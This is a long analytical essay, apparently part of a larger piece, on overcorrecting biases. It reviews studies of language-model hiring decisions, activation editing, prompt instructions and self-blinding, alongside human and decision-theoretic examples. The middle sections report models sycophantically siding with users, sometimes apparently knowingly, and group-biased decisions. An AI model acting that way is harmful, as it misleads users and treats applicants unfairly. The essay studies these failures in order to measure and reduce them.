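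In a second task, the models played job seekers and rated their own interest in the adverts. Unlike most of these audits, this task included a blinded baseline, a version in which the researchers left race unspecified. For inclusive adverts, average interest was 8.18 with no stated race, 8.11 for White job seekers, and between 8.43 and 8.52 for the other three groups. Stating a race raised the scores of non-White job seekers and hardly changed those of White ones. For exclusionary adverts, interest was 7.45 with no stated race and 6.88 for Black job seekers. Playing a job seeker is different from choosing an employee, but a hiring audit could easily include the same comparison.

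### Removing race and gender inside the model

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models which seemed fair in simple tests favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points when the task included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture. The models did this even though every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. The preference remained about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description, so the models were not just following Meta's stated wishes.

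Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias by editing the models' activations, the numbers a language model uses to represent each piece of text as it processes it. They averaged the activations for text about Black people and, separately, for text about White people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave them a direction along which the model seems to represent race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

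The edit moves every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

Here **v** is the original activation, **u** is the direction, with a length of one, and *b* is the midpoint. If text about White people averages 3 along the direction and text about Black people averages 7, the midpoint is 5. The edit, a form of blinding inside the model, moves an activation at 7 down by two and one at 3 up by two, and leaves everything unrelated to that direction unchanged.

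In four open models, the edit reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than one. It also worked when the CV had no name but mentioned a historically Black college, a clue that ordinary anonymisation could miss. The edit lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. In settings where the models had shown little bias, it changed their overall acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points.

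Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They searched for the part of each model's activations that represented race and replaced it with an average over all applicants. In university admissions, this reduced LLaMA's bias by 32%. It reduced Gemma's bias by between 37% and 57%, but changing the prompt's format could stop the method from working. The two studies used different models and different ways of finding the representation of race, so it isn't clear which of these explains the difference in their results.

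Neither study can show whether the tilt towards Black candidates is an overcorrection. Hiding race will remove the tilt whether the model was trained to favour diversity or to offset a prejudice it never had.

Wang and colleagues tried to locate the effect of post-training inside the largest Olmo-3 model they tested. They changed one candidate's label and measured how far this pushed the model's internal state towards choosing that candidate. Early in processing, the base and post-trained versions responded almost identically. By the final stage, post-training had shifted the response in favour of women and Black candidates and slightly against disabled candidates. This matches the models' decisions and suggests that post-training changed how they use the labels late in processing. The result doesn't show which part of the training caused the change.

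### Whether the tilt is an error

Most of these audits assume a standard of equal treatment, under which two people with the same CV should have the same chance whatever their race or gender. Gao and colleagues argue that a screening tool fails this standard if it favours any group. The average tilts Wang and colleagues measured clearly fail it.

A model that favours one group can fail this standard and still pass the rule of thumb US regulators use, which treats a selection rate below four fifths of another group's as a sign of possible discrimination. If a model chose Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, the White rate would be about 93% of the Black rate, well above the 80% threshold.

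Others think employers should make some allowance for disadvantage, either because of unequal schooling, as with the honour-society applicants, or to make up for past exclusion. Kitahara and Yamaguchi note that researchers disagree about whether preferring historically disadvantaged groups is a bias or a remedy, and say they use "overcorrection" only as a description.

Someone would still have to decide how large the allowance should be. A model that gives Black candidates 8% more selections has gone too far for an employer who thinks 5% would be fair, but not far enough for one who thinks 15% would be. Wang and colleagues' experiment can't settle which employer is right, because they assigned race independently of ability. Their Black candidates were no more able than White candidates with the same CV. Real Black applicants may be more able than White applicants with the same CV, but no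 audit of invented CVs can show whether they are.

Making allowances for disadvantage also can't justify the whole pattern. Such allowances would favour disabled candidates, or at least not penalise them, and US disability law expects employers to make reasonable accommodations for them. The average post-trained model chose disabled candidates less often than equally qualified people without a disability, which is an error by either standard.

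## Language models told to ignore what they know

An employer whose hiring model favours some candidates usually can't retrain it or edit its activations. An easier option is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore race and gender. The task is then much like that of a juror who must disregard a recording.

With a language model, unlike a juror, researchers can open a new conversation, leave out the information it was told to ignore, and see how the same model answers. This lets them find the bias in a single decision and check how much of it an instruction removes.

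### Two early studies at Anthropic

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked models whether a law professor should admit a student to a popular class. The prompt gave the student's race, sex, grades and admission test score. The researchers measured how the probability of a "yes" changed when they replaced "Black" with "white". They then added an instruction to make sure the recommendation was fair and did not depend on race or gender. In a third version, before answering, the model also had to write out how it could avoid discrimination.

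Without the instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an identical white student. With the instruction and the written reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student. The correction was more than three times the size of the original bias and left the model further from equal treatment. A model about a third as large went from 15 points against Black students to 5 points in their favour with the instruction alone, so it also overcorrected but ended up much closer to equal treatment than it began.

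The instruction's effect also depended on how much post-training the model had received. Ganguli and colleagues tested the largest model at several points during reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. Given the same instruction each time, the model still disfavoured Black students by 15 points after 50 training steps, treated the two groups equally after about 600, and favoured Black students by 10 points by step 1,000. A developer who tested the model at step 600 would have found no bias, but could not have relied on the same instruction for a later version.

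On a test of stereotypes, similar instructions corrected too little. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab on Uber, and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The instruction alone reduced the largest model's bias score by about 43%, and together with written reasoning it reduced the score by about 84%.

*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) disputes that models have a real capacity to correct themselves, and argues that they are not morally sensitive and make poor use of feedback. Even if that is true, an instruction can change a model's answers, but there is less reason to expect the change to be the right size.

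The second study, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. Without special instructions, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, much like the hiring models whose tilts came from post-training. It was less favourable to older people.

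Two of the best instructions reduced the average discrimination score to about 0.15. A group with that score would get a "yes" about 54% of the time if the comparison group got one 50% of the time. One of the instructions said that discrimination was illegal. The other said that the full profile had appeared only because of a technical quirk, and asked Claude to imagine a version without the protected characteristics.

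Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether the instructions had distorted Claude's decisions. The new answers correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, which they considered a good result. But race and gender had influenced the original answers, so agreement with them doesn't show that the new ones were accurate. A correlation also misses any change that affects every answer equally, such as an instruction making Claude more favourable to everybody by the same amount. A blinded baseline would have avoided both problems.

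### Comparing two models with their blinded answers

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, added that baseline. They started from the same 70 decisions but found serious faults in the prompts, which a language model had written. In two of them "yes" was the bad outcome, such as when the question was whether to suspend an account. The wording also changed with race and gender. One prompt called a 60-year-old white woman applying to join the military "elderly", while the matching prompt called a Hispanic woman of the same age "young". Of the sets of prompts that should have differed only in race, 91% also differed in other ways, so some of the discrimination in the 2023 study may have been a response to wording.

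Christian and Mazor dropped five decisions and rewrote the other 65 as fixed templates. Filling in two genders and four races gave 520 prompts. They also wrote a version of each decision that left out race and gender and called the person "they". They used the answers to those 65 prompts as the blinded baseline. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. Both are well behind the best models of late 2026.

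Before a language model produces a word, it gives each possible word a score called a logit. The "yes" logit minus the "no" logit shows how strongly the model favours "yes". If those are the only two options, a difference of 0 means a 50% chance of "yes", 1 means 73%, and 3 means 95%. Negative differences favour "no". The table shows the average distance between the models' answers and their blinded answers on this scale, regardless of direction.

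| Instruction | Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved both models further from their blinded answers. The question that asked directly for the blinded answer was the worst. A shift of 9.24 logits multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 10,000, but it doesn't always change the decision, because a model that moves from 5 to 14 logits was already almost certain of "yes". However, Christian and Mazor report that this question also made "yes" much more likely, particularly where the blinded answer was "no", so it probably changed some decisions.

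For the last row, the researchers put a correctly redacted version of the decision into the conversation as if the model had written it. They then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original. Its answers were still not close to those from a new conversation.

Some of the distance may come from the wording of the prompts rather than from race or gender. The blinded prompts ended with a plain request for "yes" or "no", while the others ended with an instruction, and models often respond to small changes in wording. Adding each instruction to the blinded prompts would show how much of the distance comes from the wording.

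### How a fairer average can hide worse answers

By another measure, the instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people after each of the first three instructions. With the redacted copy in the conversation, neither model showed a statistically detectable effect of race or gender.

Both findings can be true because differences between groups, unlike distances from the baseline, can cancel out. Suppose a woman and a man each submit the same two loan applications. These invented figures show how strongly the model leans towards "yes", in logits.

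| Case | Blinded | No instruction | Told to ignore gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| First application, woman | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| First application, man | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Second application, woman | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Second application, man | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Average gap in the woman's favour | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average distance from blinded answer | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |

The instruction removes the average gap between women and men, so an audit of group averages would find no bias. But it leaves the bias in the first application unchanged and reverses the bias in the second. It also makes the model more favourable to everybody, so the first application, which the blinded model would reject, now succeeds for both applicants.

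Qwen changed in a similar way. Mentioning race and gender made its answers more favourable on average than its blinded answers, and they were still too favourable with each of the three simple instructions. In that respect the instructions did not overcorrect. Qwen already leaned too far towards "yes" without them, and the evidence for that lean was stronger with them.

The clearest overcorrections came from a decision about a college scholarship. The table shows the gap in logits between male and female applicants, with positive numbers favouring men.

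| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Gap after instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.67 | What would you have decided if you didn't know? | −1.95 |
| Qwen | −0.22 | Do not discriminate | +1.19 |

GPT-4.1 initially gave men about twice the odds of a "yes" that it gave women, but after the instruction it gave women about seven times the odds it gave men. Qwen went from slightly favouring women to giving men more than three times the odds. The correction was roughly four times the size of the original gap for GPT-4.1 and six times for Qwen, so both models ended up more biased than before.

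This scenario isn't typical, since Christian and Mazor chose it as an example and say that such reversals happened in a subset of cases. GPT-4.1's initial gap was only a little more than twice its standard error, and a few gaps of that size could arise by chance among 65 decisions. The gaps after the instructions are much harder to attribute to chance. If GPT-4.1 had no real preference initially, the instructions created a bias instead of overcorrecting one.

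Christian and Mazor compare these failures to hindsight bias, in which people can't recover what they would have predicted before they learned the outcome. A model that can't reproduce the answer it would have given without the information may have to do what people do, and correct its answer using a theory of how the information biased it.

### Sending the question to a fresh copy

Christian and Mazor propose self-blinding as a remedy. They gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a new copy of itself that could not see the original conversation. For instance, when GPT-4.1 was asked whether to publish a photographer's picture, it could send the copy everything except the photographer's race and gender, read the reply and then give its own answer.

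The models often didn't use the tool.

| Instruction | Qwen consulted a copy | GPT-4.1 consulted a copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% |
| Do not discriminate | 1% | 0% |
| Ignore race and gender | 30% | 24% |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 8% | 35% |

Redaction was also unreliable. When GPT-4.1 consulted a copy after the last two instructions, it never stated the person's race or gender outright, but it left in a gendered pronoun 33% and 18% of the time, respectively. Qwen left one in 78% and 65% of the time, and sometimes stated the race or gender as well. The models also sometimes left out the question, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation.

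Christian and Mazor therefore tested the second half of the method separately. They wrote the redacted prompts themselves, showed each model a "yes" or "no" from its copy, and measured whether the model went along with it. They then combined the results:

*P*(yes) = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Here *q* is the probability that the blinded copy says "yes", *a* is the probability that the model says "yes" after the copy says "yes", and *b* is the probability that the model says "yes" after the copy says "no". If *q* is 70%, *a* is 95% and *b* is 10%, the model's overall probability of saying "yes" is 69.5%, almost the same as the copy's.

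Both models mostly followed their copies. With each of the three simple instructions, their answers were closer to the blinded baseline than with no instruction and no copy, and neither model significantly favoured any group.

These results depend on someone redacting the prompt correctly. A user who can do that could also send the model only the redacted version and accept its answer. Self-blinding would be more useful if models learned to redact reliably, since they could then handle thousands of applications without a person preparing each one. The method also leaves a record that anyone can read, showing what the model sent to its copy, what the copy replied and whether the model overruled it.

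### Siding with the user, or against them

Christian and Mazor ran a parallel experiment on sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user. They wrote 60 disputes, including one between roommates who disagree about when to wash up. For each dispute, they gave the model both people's accounts, labelled "my side" and "their side", and asked which it would support. Then they swapped the labels. A model that judged only the dispute would support the same person either way.

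Labelling a position as the user's own raised Qwen's support for it by 16.10 logits and GPT-4.1's by 9.34. Instructions made little difference to Qwen, which still favoured the user by more than 11 logits. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

When the prompt said not to be "sycophantic or biased in my favor just because I'm the one asking", GPT-4.1 favoured the other person by 5.94 logits. The correction was about 1.6 times the original bias toward the user. The error was still smaller on average than without the instruction, but asking for a fair hearing now put the user at a disadvantage.

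The wording may explain why only this instruction overshot. It specifies the direction of the bias, whereas the other two are requests to disregard who the user is. GPT-4.1 could have shifted its answers away from the user's side, with nothing in the instruction to indicate how far. Results from one instruction and one model can't establish this. A simple test would be to ask for no bias "in my favour or against me" and see whether the reversal disappears.

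GPT-4.1 also sided against the user in a minority of disputes before it was given any instruction, and shifting it further against the user would make those answers worse.

The models rarely managed to blind themselves in these disputes. Qwen almost never consulted a copy, and GPT-4.1 often gave its copy too little information. When the researchers supplied the blinded answers, with the two people labelled by random letters, both models became much less sycophantic. But they accepted the copy's answer more often when it helped the user. Qwen did so 94% of the time when the copy agreed with the user and 89% when it didn't, and GPT-4.1 did so 83% and 76% of the time. (The paper also gives Qwen's overall rate as 85%, which can't be right if those two figures are.)

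Christian and Mazor take this as evidence that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but the figures don't support a conclusion that strong. The user's identity was still in the models' context when they gave their final answers, so the original bias could have affected those answers too, without any decision to favour the user.

### Less sycophantic or just more stubborn

Newer models also respond to anti-sycophancy prompts, but the prompts can make them reject useful information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They added a claim supporting a different answer from the model's own and attributed it either to the user or to a reliable-sounding source, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool.

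They then tried prompts that warned against deferring to the user and mentioned no other source. The models adopted fewer of the user's claims, but also fewer of the reliable sources' claims, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87). As with Gemini's popes, the correction applied to cases it wasn't meant for, and the models became less willing to change their answers in general.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Without any such prompt, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 look much less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates rose to 27% and 98%.

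It's debatable whether Opus 5's low figure is an error. The added claim was wrong in half of the questions, so a model that always believed the textbook would have been wrong half the time. Shapira and colleagues argue that the right standard is how well supported a claim seems when the model reads it, and by that standard Opus 5 gave a reliable source too little weight.

Training can produce the same trade-off. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user disagreed without giving a reason. They tested each model on four sets of questions. In the worst case, a Llama model gave in to unsupported disagreement 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes 54 points less often when given good evidence.

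The trade-off wasn't universal. For three of the models, the training reduced unwarranted changes of answer on all four sets of questions and interfered with warranted ones on three. On one of the remaining sets, the same Llama model improved in both respects. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, rarely made unwarranted changes before the training but made them more often on every set afterward. Ma and colleagues also trained models on both goals together, which reduced the trade-off for some models but did not eliminate it.

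There is weaker evidence that models lean against the user when someone else could be harmed. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) framed sycophancy as a bet in which siding with the user made another person lose. According to The Prompt Index's *Sycophancy in LLMs*, an online summary of their work, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a Mistral model overcorrected when a third party was involved.

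A blinded answer could help here too. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) paired ordinary questions with versions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and trained the model to answer the second version as it would answer the first. The size of each correction therefore comes from the model's own blinded answer and not from a general warning. Because the user in these examples is always wrong, such training also needs a test like that of Ma and colleagues, to check whether the model still listens to a user who offers good evidence.

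### Instructions against anchoring

Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it, and instructions seem to correct it too little. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) cites a study by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to ignore the number or to reason step by step.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models and found that longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring either. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring problems but did not reverse it. With so few problems, the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057).

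On four of the other five biases that Kraishan tested, the models leaned in the opposite direction from people, but only the reversal for gain and loss framing was statistically reliable. Overcorrection in training is one possible explanation, but the experiment included no base models, so it can't show whether the models once had the human bias.

Models sometimes overshoot an anchor without any instruction. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) measured anchoring on a scale where 0 means the anchor has no effect and 1 means estimates move as far as the anchor does. People score about 0.49. The model typically scored 0 on general-knowledge questions, where it knew the answer, and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. In 3 to 4% of the invented cases, it rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger.

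It is unclear whether the high scores show a bias. When a quantity is invented, the number in the prompt is the only information the model has, so using it may be sensible. Hiding the number would leave the model with nothing to base an estimate on.

### When a blinded answer is the wrong standard

Blinding also gives a worse answer when the hidden fact is relevant. Christian and Mazor left age out of their experiment partly because the law sometimes requires a decision-maker to consider it. The US military has age limits for recruits, for example, and a model that isn't given an applicant's age can't apply them. Christian and Mazor also left out Native American applicants, partly because some prompts concerned visas and Native Americans have immigration options that other groups don't. If race were removed from such a prompt, the model could miss a legal right that the applicant has.

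A user's identity can matter for similar reasons. If a doctor tells a model that a patient has already had a particular test, her job is a reason to believe her. Deleting everything about the user would reduce sycophancy but also remove that reason.

A redacted application may also still contain clues to the hidden fact, such as membership of a women's football team. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced explicit race and gender with names that suggested them, Claude's preferences became smaller but mostly remained. When clues like these remain, the blinded copy's answer contains some of the bias that redaction was supposed to remove. If a person's gender shifts a decision by 2 logits and the remaining clues shift it by 0.5, comparing the original answer with the blinded one will show a bias of only 1.5, and a model that matches the blinded answer will still be biased by 0.5.

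Redaction can also add a clue. Christian and Mazor's blinded prompts called everybody "they", which a model might take to mean that the person is non-binary. If GPT-4.1 or Qwen read it that way and favoured non-binary people, as Claude 2.0 did, their blinded answers would have been too favourable. Researchers could check by redacting the same prompts in several ways, such as by repeating "the applicant" instead of using a pronoun. If the answers differed, at least one version would be a poor baseline.

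## Why knowing that a bias exists does not reveal how much to correct

In each of the eight cases, somebody knew or suspected that a bias existed. The cases differed in whether people also knew its direction, its size, and its presence, meaning whether it affected the judgement at hand. The table lists the basketball referees separately from other evaluators because the referees could read a measurement of their profession's bias.

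| Case | Knowledge of the bias | Correction | Result | Check in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers and a speaker | A possible source; readers had to guess direction, size and presence | Readers adjusted their own opinions | About right for casual readers, apparently too far for careful ones | None |
| Mock jurors | Direction, but not size | A judge told them to disregard evidence | Usually too little, but too far for some careful jurors | None for the jurors |
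| Evaluators and race | Direction of prejudice in general, but not its size or presence in themselves | Perhaps an allowance for Black applicants and writers | Leniency towards them, possibly for other reasons | None |
| Basketball referees | Direction and average size | Perhaps closer attention to the contact | Average bias near zero | Reviews of calls, which had missed the original bias |
| Reaching for a target | Everything: 45° on every movement | An exact change of aim | On target, then too far, then mostly back on target | After every movement |
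| British pollsters in 2017 | Direction and size of the 2015 error | Better samples and stronger turnout adjustments | Conservative lead about five points too large | None before the vote |
| Gemini's images | Direction in similar models | Tuning to show a range of people | Wrong for historical people, unclear for ordinary requests | Possible before launch |
| Hiring models | Direction and size of human employers' bias | Post-training against prejudice | Tilts towards women and Black candidates, probably without a reversal | Possible, by testing the base model |
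| Models told to ignore facts | A possible source, named in the prompt | An instruction | Too little, too far, or further from the blinded answer | Possible, in a new conversation |

When people did know how large a bias was, it was usually not the bias they were correcting. The pollsters knew how wrong their old samples had been, but not how wrong the new ones would be. Developers of hiring models could look up how employers treat Black applicants, but a base model may not share that prejudice. The referees knew the average bias for their whole profession, but not their own. Only the people reaching for a target knew exactly how large their own bias was, and they still overshot because an unconscious process was also correcting it.

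Knowing more did not reliably produce a better correction, either. Jurors had no figure for the size of the bias and usually corrected too little, while pollsters had a precise one and corrected too much. Being able to check the result seems to matter more, provided someone checks it. The table can't show how common overcorrection is, because researchers and journalists are more likely to examine a correction that seems to have gone wrong.

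*Monocultural Biases* (2026), a newer audit of hiring models, also compares models before and after post-training. The base models leaned very slightly against Black candidates, with an average effect of −0.003 on the study's hiring measure. Post-training moved this by +0.015, to about +0.012, which reversed the lean. The base models tested by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, already leaned slightly towards Black candidates. If post-training was meant to remove the original lean, the correction was about five times as large as needed, although both figures are small. Post-training also moved the models by +0.011 for women and by −0.036 for candidates over 40. A correction for prejudice in general should have helped older candidates too, so overcorrection can't explain the whole pattern.

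### An average bias and a single judgement

The base models also differ widely around the average of −0.003. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 were biased against Black candidates, at −0.07 and −0.06, while GLM 4 and Ernie 4.5 were biased in their favour, at +0.04 and +0.03. Adding 0.003 to every model's figure would bring the average to zero but leave these four models about as biased as before.

Evidence of a bias is usually an average like this, but a correction has to change individual judgements. With people, better evidence is often unavailable. Christian and Mazor point out that nobody can establish whether a single human decision was biased, because the same person can't also make it without knowing the biasing fact. Tests of implicit bias don't solve this problem, because they measure a person's general tendency, not whether it affected a particular decision.

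Suppose the bias averages *m* and varies from case to case with variance *σ*². If someone subtracts the same correction *c* every time, the mean squared error is:

*σ*² + (*m* − *c*)²

The second term is zero when *c* equals *m*, so the average bias is the best fixed correction by this measure. Without correction, the error is *σ*² + *m*², so when *m* is positive, a fixed correction reduces the error only if it is between 0 and 2*m*. The first term doesn't depend on *c*, so no fixed correction can reduce it.

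A grader with four friends in the class might mark their essays 1, 3, 5 and 7 points too high. His average bias would be four points, and the variance would be five.

| Points subtracted | Remaining errors | Mean squared error | Friends marked too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1, +3, +5, +7 | 21 | 0 |
| 2 | −1, +1, +3, +5 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | −3, −1, +1, +3 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | −5, −3, −1, +1 | 9 | 3 |
| 8 | −7, −5, −3, −1 | 21 | 4 |
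| 10 | −9, −7, −5, −3 | 41 | 4 |

Even the best fixed correction overshoots for two of the four friends. When a bias varies symmetrically around its average, correcting by the average overshoots in about half of the cases, because the bias in those cases is smaller than the average. A single overshoot is therefore poor evidence that the correction was too large overall.

If the bias varies a lot, even the best fixed correction achieves little. Across the four British elections from 2015 to 2024, the final polls understated the Conservative lead by an average of about 2.5 points. Adding 2.5 points to the lead every time would have reduced the typical error (root mean square) only from 5.5 points to 5.0, and would have increased the 2017 error to 7.9. This correction relies on hindsight, since nobody could have calculated the average in 2015. The 2017 error partly reflects the pollsters' overcorrection,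 so these figures don't describe an uncorrected bias.

The grader's remaining errors cancel out in the class average, but a friend who loses three earned points gains nothing when another friend gets three unearned ones. Writing about sycophancy, Christian and Mazor similarly argue that each decision is a potential harm, so a bias in favour of one user does not offset a bias against another.

### No sign that a correction is complete

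A corrected judgement doesn't show how much bias is left. A grader who subtracts four points and writes down 58 can't tell from the number whether he should have subtracted two or six. He may not even know how much he has already corrected. Petty, Wegener and White suggest that corrections can become less conscious with practice. A grader who has spent years making allowances for friendship might make one without noticing and then subtract the four points as well.

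In *The Sin of Underconfidence* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky addresses people who study biases in order to reason better. They know that they are biased but not by how much, so they are tempted to "correct a little more, and then a little more", without knowing whether they have already gone too far.

Yudkowsky's main example is overconfidence. People who have read dozens of experiments on overconfidence may lower their opinion of their own abilities too far, especially if they don't know how overconfident they were. He thinks social pressure pushes them in the same direction, because overconfidence looks like pride and can end in public humiliation, while excessive modesty looks rather nice.

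People might overcorrect more often than they undercorrect partly because of how they decide when to stop correcting. Difficulty in estimating a bias doesn't by itself explain the imbalance. Suppose a grader knows that his bias towards any friend is 1, 3, 5 or 7 points, but not which. If he keeps subtracting until he is certain that no favouritism remains, he has to subtract 7 points, which is too much in three of the four cases. He overcorrects because he checks only for remaining favouritism, and not for whether he has subtracted too much.

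But this temptation can't be universal, since jurors usually correct too little. Yudkowsky's evidence for it is also thin. He says underconfidence seems quite common among the aspiring rationalists he meets, and that experiments have sometimes found overcorrection. He gives no measurement of how often people keep adding to a correction.

He advises testing one's ability instead of arguing one's estimate of it up or down. In an example from his childhood, his scores on practice tests for a maths exam were getting worse. He looked over his answer sheet and found that he had been writing correct answers and then erasing them. When he decided to trust his first instinct, his score rose above where it had started. He says he needed the test to learn this.

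Yudkowsky calls underconfidence a "stopping mistake" because it prevents people from getting the experience that would correct it. Someone who overestimates their ability may attempt something difficult, fail, and learn from it, while someone who underestimates it may never try. Other corrections can have the same effect. An employer who overcorrects for favouritism by rejecting good candidates who are his friends never sees how well they would have worked.

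A test also has to measure the right thing. Yudkowsky planned to test himself in an unprepared debate against a theist who had reportedly beaten Christopher Hitchens. Several readers objected that a public debate mostly tests performance and debating tricks. He could have lost and wrongly concluded that he was a worse reasoner than he had thought. Another reader preferred tests that are part of ordinary work, such as trying to write a program correctly on the first try.

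### When overshooting is the sensible choice

People may also have good reasons to overshoot. Under mean squared error, two points of leftover favouritism are as bad as two points of overshoot. Someone who considers leftover favouritism worse should correct by more than the average bias, and will then overshoot most of the time.

Suppose each point of leftover bias costs *u* and each point of overshoot costs *o*. Increasing the correction by a small amount saves *u* per point if the bias is larger than the current correction, and costs *o* per point if it isn't. The corrector should therefore stop when the two balance:

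*u* × P(bias is larger) = *o* × P(bias is smaller)

The best correction, meaning the one that minimizes expected harm, has a probability of *u*/(*u* + *o*) of being larger than the bias, where *u* is the harm from each unit of leftover bias and *o* is the harm from each unit of overcorrection. If leftover bias is three times as harmful per unit, the best correction overshoots three times in four.

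Suppose a grader thinks his bias in favor of a friend could be anything from zero to eight points, with every value equally likely. Suppose also that a point of leftover bias is three times as bad as a point of overcorrection.

| Points subtracted | Chance of overshooting | Average leftover bias | Average overshoot | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
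| 6 | 75% | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 8 | 100% | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Subtracting six points is the best choice here, although subtracting four would give a smaller mean squared error. If overcorrection were worse than leftover bias by the same factor, he should subtract only two. The formula also means that a person who considers leftover bias worse should usually correct more when they are less certain how large the bias is. If the grader learned that his bias was between three and five points, his average estimate would still be four, but his best correction would fall from six points to 4.5.

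Doubt about whether the bias is present at all, by contrast, reduces the best correction. Suppose the grader thinks there is an even chance that he has no bias, and that otherwise it is equally likely to be anything from zero to eight. If overcorrecting and undercorrecting are equally bad, he should subtract nothing. If undercorrecting is three times as bad, he should subtract four, but once he is more than 75% sure that there is no bias, he should again subtract nothing. This makes a routine correction hard to justify where a bias is probably absent, as it was in requests for pictures of popes.

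Econlib suggests that a mixture of undercorrection and overcorrection could be rational. A difference in how much harm the two errors do is a better reason for this than random error. Sensible people would overcorrect when leftover bias is worse and undercorrect when overshooting is worse, so even consistent errors in one direction wouldn't prove that they had reasoned badly.

If people decide how much to correct by weighing the harm of overcorrecting against the harm of undercorrecting, their corrections should change when those harms change. Evidence from mock jurors counts against this. Criminal law treats convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one, so we would expect jurors who are told to ignore incriminating evidence to overcorrect. On average they undercorrect, although this may be partly because some see no reason to ignore the evidence.

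The careful jurors in the study by Sommers and Kassin at least erred in the expected direction when the wiretap was unreliable. But they erred in their estimates of how likely the defendant was to be guilty, and those estimates shouldn't allow for the harm of a wrongful conviction, because the standard of proof already does. Suppose a juror will convict only if she is at least 90% sure, and the evidence makes her 92% sure. If she lowers her estimate to 85% as a precaution and acquits, she has counted the same harm twice. She might be right to want a higher standard than 90%, but then she should raise the standard and leave her estimate alone.

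People who overcorrect on purpose should know that they have probably gone too far. That doesn't fit the leniency towards Black applicants, which Axt and colleagues call unintentional. People could still respond to one kind of error being more harmful than the other without realising it, but then they wouldn't have weighed whether that difference justifies overcorrecting.

Undercorrection and overcorrection may also harm different people. An evaluator who fears seeming prejudiced may suffer for any remaining bias, whereas overcorrection harms the applicant. Overcorrecting could then be rational for the evaluator but unfair to the applicant. A university that wanted graders to overcorrect for favouritism would need to justify giving the graders' friends lower marks than they deserve, since those friends have done nothing wrong.

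The objection therefore refutes the view that every overshoot is a mistake, but using the formula still requires a realistic range for the size of the bias. If the grader believes his bias is between zero and eight points when it is really between zero and two, he will subtract six and always overshoot by at least four. He can't discover that his range is wrong by deciding how much worse leftover bias is than overcorrection.

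### Measuring the bias and adjusting in steps

The most direct way to find a realistic range is to measure the bias against known answers or, for the grader, against his own blind marks. With a variance of five, twenty essays would be enough to estimate his average bias to within about one point. More essays would make that estimate more precise, but the best fixed correction would be no more accurate for an individual essay.

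If he can't measure the bias precisely at first, he can adjust his correction repeatedly. Suppose the university tells him each term how far his marks for friends are from the blind marks, and he changes his correction by a share of that error. This share is called the gain, *g*. Each round of feedback then multiplies the residual bias by 1 − *g*:

*r*(next) = (1 − *g*) × *r*

A grader who starts with a bias of eight points would have these residual biases:

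| Gain | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 8 | −12 | 18 | −27 | 40.5 |

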